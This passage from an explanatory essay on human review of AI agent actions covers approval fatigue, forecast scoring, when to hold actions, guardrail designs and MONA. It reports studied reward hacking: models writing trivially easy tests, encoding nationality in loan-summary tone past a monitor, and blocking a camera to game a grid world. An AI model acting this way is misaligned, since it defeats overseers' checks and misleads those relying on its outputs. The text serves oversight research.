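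An agent working in a sandbox needs less permission, so sandboxing can also reduce the number of permission prompts without requiring reviewers to judge more quickly. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* cites an Anthropic figure of 84% fewer prompts in Claude Code with this method. Sandboxing works only if somebody has set up the sandbox correctly, and it can't help with an action such as a refund, which has to reach a real payment system.

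### What critics of human approval propose

Mitchell and colleagues think the problem is more fundamental than tedious prompts, and write that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who delegate work to agents get less practice at it, so they gradually lose the skill they need to notice mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. If a company trains its agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the agent learns to write confident summaries that discourage close reading.

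The paper is a position paper, and the evidence for lasting damage is still thin. One of the studies it cites measured brain activity in people writing essays with a language model, which is quite a different task from reviewing an agent's commands. The feedback loop is a plausible risk, but the paper does not test it. The short-term problem, that people approve things they haven't properly read, has much better support.

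They do not want to remove people from the process. Their proposals include:

- showing a completed unit of work as a single set of changes, so that a reviewer can judge related actions together;
- requiring explicit verification before consequential actions, with alternatives to choose from instead of a single recommendation;
- breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks, along with regular practice at doing the work without AI;
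- separating the reviewer from anyone who benefits when the work goes through;
- comparing the agent's summaries with the raw logs afterwards;
- planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them.

They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise while a long plan is under way. They answer the suggestion that better explanations will solve the problem by saying that explanations can be wrong and can anchor the reader's judgement, which fits what Jain's team found. They acknowledge that users may dislike tools that slow them down, and that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance that employers could misuse.

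Planting errors deserves particular attention because it would let an organisation repeat Anthropic's experiment on its own staff and work. Suppose the shop slips 20 wrong refunds into the manager's queue over a month and she catches three. Twenty is too few to measure her detection rate precisely (the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 38%), but enough to show that she misses most wrong refunds. The shop could then cut the number of refunds she sees, improve what the screen shows her, or stop counting her approval as a safeguard. The software would have to block payment on planted refunds, even if she approves them.

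## Whether an action review can be rewritten as claims and forecasts

Reviewers might do better if they answered several precise questions instead of one vague one. Annotators agreed far more often about whether an agent had completed a subgoal than about whether it had worked well. Perhaps, then, action review is really ordinary claim-checking:

1. Whether an action is acceptable depends on propositions about the facts, the agent's authorisation and the consequences.
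2. A reviewer can assess each of these propositions on evidence.
3. Action review is therefore claim-checking with a longer list.

The argument doesn't require certainty, since fact-checkers also work from incomplete evidence. Researchers are already designing oversight along these lines. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that would assign probabilities to true-or-false statements in ordinary language, including statements about the harm an action would cause. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) proposes having two AI debaters argue over whether a step is "the right next action" in a research task. One debater breaks its answer into subclaims, and the other gives each subclaim a probability.

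### The refund as six claims

The shop's $80 refund can be written out in this way:

| Claim | How a reviewer can assess it |
|---|---|
| The parcel arrived nine days late. | Check now, in the tracking record |
| The shop lets the agent refund $80 for this without asking the manager. | Check now, in the policy and the manager's messages |
| The customer has not already disputed the payment with her bank. | Check now, with the payment company |
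| Without a refund, she would stop buying from the shop. | Forecast only |
| After the refund, she will not go to her bank as well. | Forecast only |
| The likely benefits of the refund justify the risk of paying twice. | Value judgment |

A fact-checker could handle the first three, because a dispute that already exists is only a hidden effect.

The shop will eventually learn whether the customer went to her bank, but because it refunded her, it will never learn whether she would have left without a refund. It could refuse refunds to a random sample of similar customers and count how many leave, but the share who left would only be a forecast of what she would have done.

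The sixth claim may require a value judgment as well as arithmetic. With the earlier figures, the refund is worth $30 more to the shop than doing nothing, but that calculation counts only the shop's money. A manager may think that the shop also owes something to a customer it has let down, and she can't work out how much from any record.

### Nobody supplies the list

A fact-checker starts with a claim that somebody else made, but a reviewer has to come up with the six claims. The reviewer could judge all six correctly and still approve a bad refund because they didn't think to check a seventh, such as whether the person complaining is the person who paid.

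Adding one broad question, such as "Will this action cause serious harm?", helps cover what the list leaves out. Debate also helps, because the opposing debater has a reason to point out omissions. But whoever answers the broad question still has to think of the ways things could go wrong.

Arbital's *Informed oversight* explains why reviewing an action can be hard even for an overseer smarter than the agent. If an agent submits part of a Sudoku solution, it can prove that the part is good by showing the completed grid. But if it submits a picture of a cat, the overseer may need to know whether the picture contains a hidden message. A commenter on the page points out that there may be a short proof that the picture is bad but none that it is good. Most actions are more like the picture. A reviewer can show that a refund is wrong by finding one fault, but failing to find one doesn't show that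 the refund is right.

Debate has a related weakness. A debater may make an obfuscated argument, which is a false argument whose flaw neither side can find in a reasonable time. Buhl and colleagues rely on a newer form of debate designed to make this a losing strategy. They acknowledge that some good judgments, such as a researcher's sense of which project is promising, may be hard to defend step by step.

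### Consequences as forecasts

The fourth and fifth claims seem to be a problem for the argument because they are predictions, which many fact-checkers refuse to rate. One reply is that the reviewer only needs to know how likely an outcome is on the present evidence. Bengio and colleagues make this precise by fixing the data and the starting probabilities. "The chance of harm is below 1%" is then either true or false, even though nobody knows whether the harm will occur.

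In that sense a forecast is a claim about present evidence. But nobody can look up the answer, the exact calculation is usually impossible in practice, and two reviewers who start with different probabilities can reach different forecasts without either making a mistake. The practical test is to collect many forecasts and compare them with what happened.

The usual measure is the Brier score. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, define it as

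(p − y)²

where p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A reviewer who gives a 10% chance of a double payment scores 0.01 if there is none and 0.81 if there is one. Neither result shows that the forecast was right or wrong. As *Radar Maxima* (2025), a study of heavy-rain forecasts, explains, no single case can settle that unless the forecast was 0% or 100%.

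Suppose the shop pays 100 refunds and ten customers collect twice. Reviewer A gave every refund a 10% chance of being collected twice. Reviewer B gave 20 suspicious refunds a 40% chance and the other 80 a 2.5% chance.

| Forecast | Refunds | Double payments | Total of the squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10% | 100 | 10 | 10 × 0.81 + 90 × 0.01 = 9.00 |
| B: 40% | 20 | 8 | 8 × 0.36 + 12 × 0.16 = 4.80 |
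| B: 2.5% | 80 | 2 | 2 × 0.9506 + 78 × 0.0006 = 1.95 |

A's average is 0.09 and B's is about 0.068. Both reviewers are perfectly calibrated, meaning that each probability they gave matched how often those events happened. But only B's forecasts help the manager decide which refunds to look at. *Calibeating* (2022) gives a more extreme case, in which two well-calibrated forecasters have Brier scores of 0 and 1/4.

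Calibration can favour the less useful forecaster. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest. Her forecasts are more useful, but she is less well calibrated because one in five of her 10% forecasts comes true, rather than one in ten. Her Brier score is lower, and therefore better, at about 0.0085 compared with 0.0099.

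### Harms that are too rare to test

A reviewer who forecasts double payments well may be bad at forecasting rarer and worse events, such as an agent destroying records the shop needs. An average Brier score can hide this. Paleka's team give an example with 50 questions about events as uncertain as a coin toss and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts all the rare events perfectly but has no skill on the others averages about 0.125. One who has no skill on the rare events but is somewhat better than chance on the others averages about 0.1, which looks better because lower Brier scores are better.

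The shop could score rare events separately, but it would have few cases to score. Suppose one deletion in 1,000 destroys something important. One reviewer correctly puts the risk at 1 in 1,000, and another puts it at 1 in 10,000. There is a 61% chance that nothing goes wrong in 500 deletions. If nothing does, the second reviewer gets the better score despite underestimating the risk by a factor of ten. The shop would need about 3,000 deletions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one loss.

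Forecasters of natural disasters also face this problem. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) examined how well scores can distinguish between forecasts of events with a probability of 0.001, using 2,000 to 20,000 cases. It recommends checking, before looking at any observations, whether the expected amount of data could distinguish the forecasts. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) proposes measures designed for extreme events, because the usual definitions of calibration cover only overall performance. These measures make better use of the available cases but can't make up for having too few.

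When a reviewer blocks an action, nobody learns whether it would have done harm. The better she is at blocking harmful actions, the fewer harms remain to test her forecasts on. Running the action in a sandbox can provide some of the missing evidence, but it won't show what a customer would have done next month.

Testing reviewers on old incidents would provide more cases, but it makes cheating easy, even by accident. In an example from Paleka's team, a forecaster is tested in 2025 on a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster that knows the test date can rule out "yes", because the question could only have been settled by 2025 if she had died. Similarly, when a model reviews an old agent run, its training data may include reports of the accident. The news also underreports events that didn't happen. A test built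 from incident reports would have the same bias, since people write about the deletion that ruined a company and not about thousands of harmless ones.

Asking for more frequent forecasts doesn't necessarily help either. *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on weeks of replayed news and market data from after the models were trained. In the forecasting task, the agents that became active most often kept moving their forecasts towards a definite yes or no, and many of these confident forecasts were wrong.

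### When to hold an action

Suppose a reviewer can let an agent act now or hold the action until somebody has checked it. Let p be the chance that the action does harm, L the loss if it does, r the share of the loss that the shop can undo, and c the cost of holding. If the check would catch any problem, the reviewer should hold the action when

p(1 − r)L > c

The left side is the expected loss that nobody can undo. This is the earlier formula for a process judgment, applied to the choice between acting now and holding.

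Suppose an agent proposes to delete some old customer records. There is a 2% chance that the shop still needs them and would lose $10,000, and holding the deletion costs $50 of a developer's time. Without a backup, none of the loss can be recovered (r = 0), so the expected loss is $200 and the reviewer should hold. If a backup would recover 90% of the loss, the expected loss is $20 and the agent can proceed. The command and the chance of harm are the same in both cases, but the decision changes when the backup can recover 75% of the loss.

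The whole review is now one true-or-false claim, that p(1 − r)L is greater than c, but the shop can directly test only r, by restoring the backup on a spare machine. It has to forecast p, and L depends partly on how much the shop cares about things other than money, such as its customers' trust.

The rule is also hardest to apply when the stakes are highest. With no backup and a possible loss of $10,000, the reviewer should hold if p is above 0.5%. If the possible loss is $10 million, the threshold falls to 1 in 200,000. A reviewer would have to distinguish a risk of 1 in 100,000, which calls for holding, from one of 1 in 400,000, which doesn't. No shop will have enough cases to show that a reviewer can do this. It would be wiser to make a backup, delete a few records first, or hold all such actions by default, because these precautions work even if the estimate of p is badly wrong.

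Holding an action prevents a loss only if the check catches the problem, so the left side must be multiplied by the share of problems the check catches. The testers in Anthropic's study refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. A check that caught the same share would prevent only about $27 of the $200 expected loss, so it wouldn't be worth $50. This is a reason to improve the check rather than delete the records without one.

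Holding an action can also be dangerous. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent about to install a software patch. A predictive model would first estimate the chances that the patch fixes the flaw, interrupts an essential service or introduces a new weakness, and the system would compare these with preset thresholds. But attackers can exploit the old flaw while the patch is on hold, so that risk belongs in c. Bengio and colleagues assume in their analysis that withholding is the cautious option, and acknowledge that cases where it carries its own risks need separate treatment.

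### Weighing harm against benefit

Even a reviewer who knew every fact and every probability could be unsure whether a risk was worth taking. One reply is that people can make the value judgments beforehand and leave the reviewer with only factual questions.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a system of this kind, a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. As a guardrail for an agent, it would estimate the probability that a proposed action violates at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule, and reject the action if that probability is above a threshold. They recommend a more conservative threshold when the estimate is uncertain.

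Suppose the rule is "Don't delete other people's work", and the agent wants to delete a branch that a colleague started and the user finished. The guardrail can stop the deletion if the rule plausibly covers the branch, without deciding whose work it is. But a vague rule will block many harmless actions, and people still have to write the rule and choose the threshold for blocking an action.

The 2026 paper is more explicit about where values come in. Its guardrail estimates the chance of a harmful event that the designers have specified, and the paper calls the choice of event a "normative decision" that people should make. It adds that a definition of harm good enough to withstand a powerful optimiser would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

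Designers must even choose how to measure an increase in risk. Bengio and colleagues compare the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), with and without releasing the model's answer. Going from 1% to 2% adds about 0.70 to the log-odds, while going from 50% to 51% adds only 0.04. A guardrail with a threshold between these values would stop the first increase and allow the second. Under the holding rule, the two increases count equally because each means one more harmful case per hundred. The log-odds also don't include the size of the loss, so designers must account for it when they define the harmful event and set the threshold.

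Value judgments can also be replaced with facts about what people said. In the data for the proposed model, a contested moral statement would appear only as somebody's assertion. "The manager said that $80 was fair" is true or false even if "$80 is fair" is not. This can be enough for the shop. If the manager has the authority to set compensation, the agent needs to know only what she decided, and the sixth claim becomes another question about authorisation. But this works only if she has already made the judgment, which she can't have done for situations she never considered.

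The argument's second premise is therefore false, because evidence alone can't settle the sixth claim. A more plausible, weaker premise is that once people have decided what counts as harm and how much risk to accept, the rest of the review consists of claims and forecasts. Buhl and colleagues in effect adopt this weaker premise by limiting their proposal to questions about AI research that don't involve value judgments.

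The weaker version still depends on good forecasts, and an honest forecaster can be wrong. Bengio and colleagues mainly want to show that training is unlikely to produce a model that systematically understates harm. Their proof doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by a lack of data, and data are most likely to be lacking for rare, severe harms.

### Rewarding forecasts instead of results

Forecasts about an action become checkable claims once its consequences are known, so a reviewer who distrusts forecasts may prefer to wait. In training, though, waiting can be a mistake, because the agent may learn to influence the results that reviewers will use to judge it.

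Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, studied this problem at Google DeepMind. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that come after it:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ reduces the weight of later rewards. Under MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", the action gets credit only for

r₁ + approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways whose value the overseer can foresee. The aim is to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes several steps to earn a high reward in a way its designers don't want.

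The team compared the two methods in three experiments:

- A language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was better.
- A model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then made its decisions from the summaries. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. A monitor didn't notice. With MONA, the model's decisions didn't depend on nationality.
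- In a simple grid world, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw this happen. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera and push in two boxes. With MONA, it pushed in one.

The researchers then changed where the approval came from in the loan experiment. A fixed copy of the model made the decision from each summary, and the result of that decision became the approval. The hints about nationality came back. The observed result was a worse guide than the overseer's forecast here because the agent could shape the result through its summary.

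A more accurate forecaster could make the same mistake. Farquhar and colleagues consider an overseer who bases approval on a prediction market. Traders might notice the hidden hints and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why. But the overseer wanted to know whether it was an acceptable way to decide on loans, not just whether it would earn a high reward. A review can therefore fail even if all its forecasts are accurate, because they were the wrong forecasts to ask for.

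MONA doesn't help with one-step hacks. For example, the programming model could write code that recognises the expected tests and returns stored answers. Flattering a user is also a one-step hack, and the hindsight ratings that Liang's team tested with shoppers were meant for such problems. The two methods therefore address different failures, though Farquhar's team think foresight is the safer basis for training very capable agents.

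MONA may also make agents less capable. AlphaGo, a program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, made a famous move that experts at first took for a blunder. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. Because of this possible loss of capability, the team didn't recommend MONA for the models of early 2025.

The overseer also needs some way to foresee an action's consequences. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the ideal approval in the grid world with approval from a trained model. In the original project's data, ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5% of cases, while MONA with ideal approval led to none and produced the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. Heath's best run with learned approval also had no hacking, but it produced the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. The agent was trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about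 a million in the original, so it may have had too little training. The result doesn't show whether a learned overseer can be both safe and useful.

### When no single decision matters much

Forecasts of rare disasters matter less if no single action can cause one. In *low stakes alignment* (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and only the average over a long period matters. If a system starts to behave badly in such a situation, its developers can collect new data and retrain it before anything irreversible happens.

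In the holding rule, (1 − r)L is small for every action, so a reviewer can be wrong about p without doing much damage. Action review is most like fact-checking in this case, because correcting a fact-checking mistake also usually repairs most of the harm.

Christiano also gives a formal version. Let ρ be the largest difference that any one decision can make to the final result, k the number of decisions before retraining takes effect, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to fall short of a well-aligned system by no more than a constant multiple of

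ρk√T

If the agent makes four times as many decisions, this limit doubles, so the average loss it allows per decision halves. If a shop's agent can lose at most $80 on a refund and pays 200 refunds before each retraining, ρk is $16,000. The guarantee is useful only if the shop can afford losses of that size.

The proof requires a simpler kind of model than a neural network, and Christiano gives only informal reasons to expect a similar result for neural networks. The proof also assumes that someone can measure how good each decision was. He acknowledges that this is impossible when the relevant facts take years to emerge, and suggests aiming to match the aligned system in expectation instead.

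Buhl and colleagues describe how a developer might create low-stakes conditions for a research agent. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back a single report, after which the developer resets the data centre. AI debaters judge every action, and the developer regularly retrains the agent on the results. A separate model checks the report several times, and the developer uses the report only if it passes every check. These precautions limit how much damage the agent can do before someone corrects it. Buhl and colleagues accept that retraining would come too late where a few errors could cause great harm, and that the developer would then need a different argument.

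Decisions that are each low-stakes can still add up to a bad result. Christiano warns that a situation could deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces", none of which people understand. Retraining corrects only the mistakes that reviewers recognise, and Buhl's team say that debates about individual actions may miss errors that are harmless alone but harmful together. If the shop's agent overpays every refund by a few dollars, each one may pass review. Retraining would then have no flagged errors to correct, and the manager may not notice the loss until she does the annual accounts.
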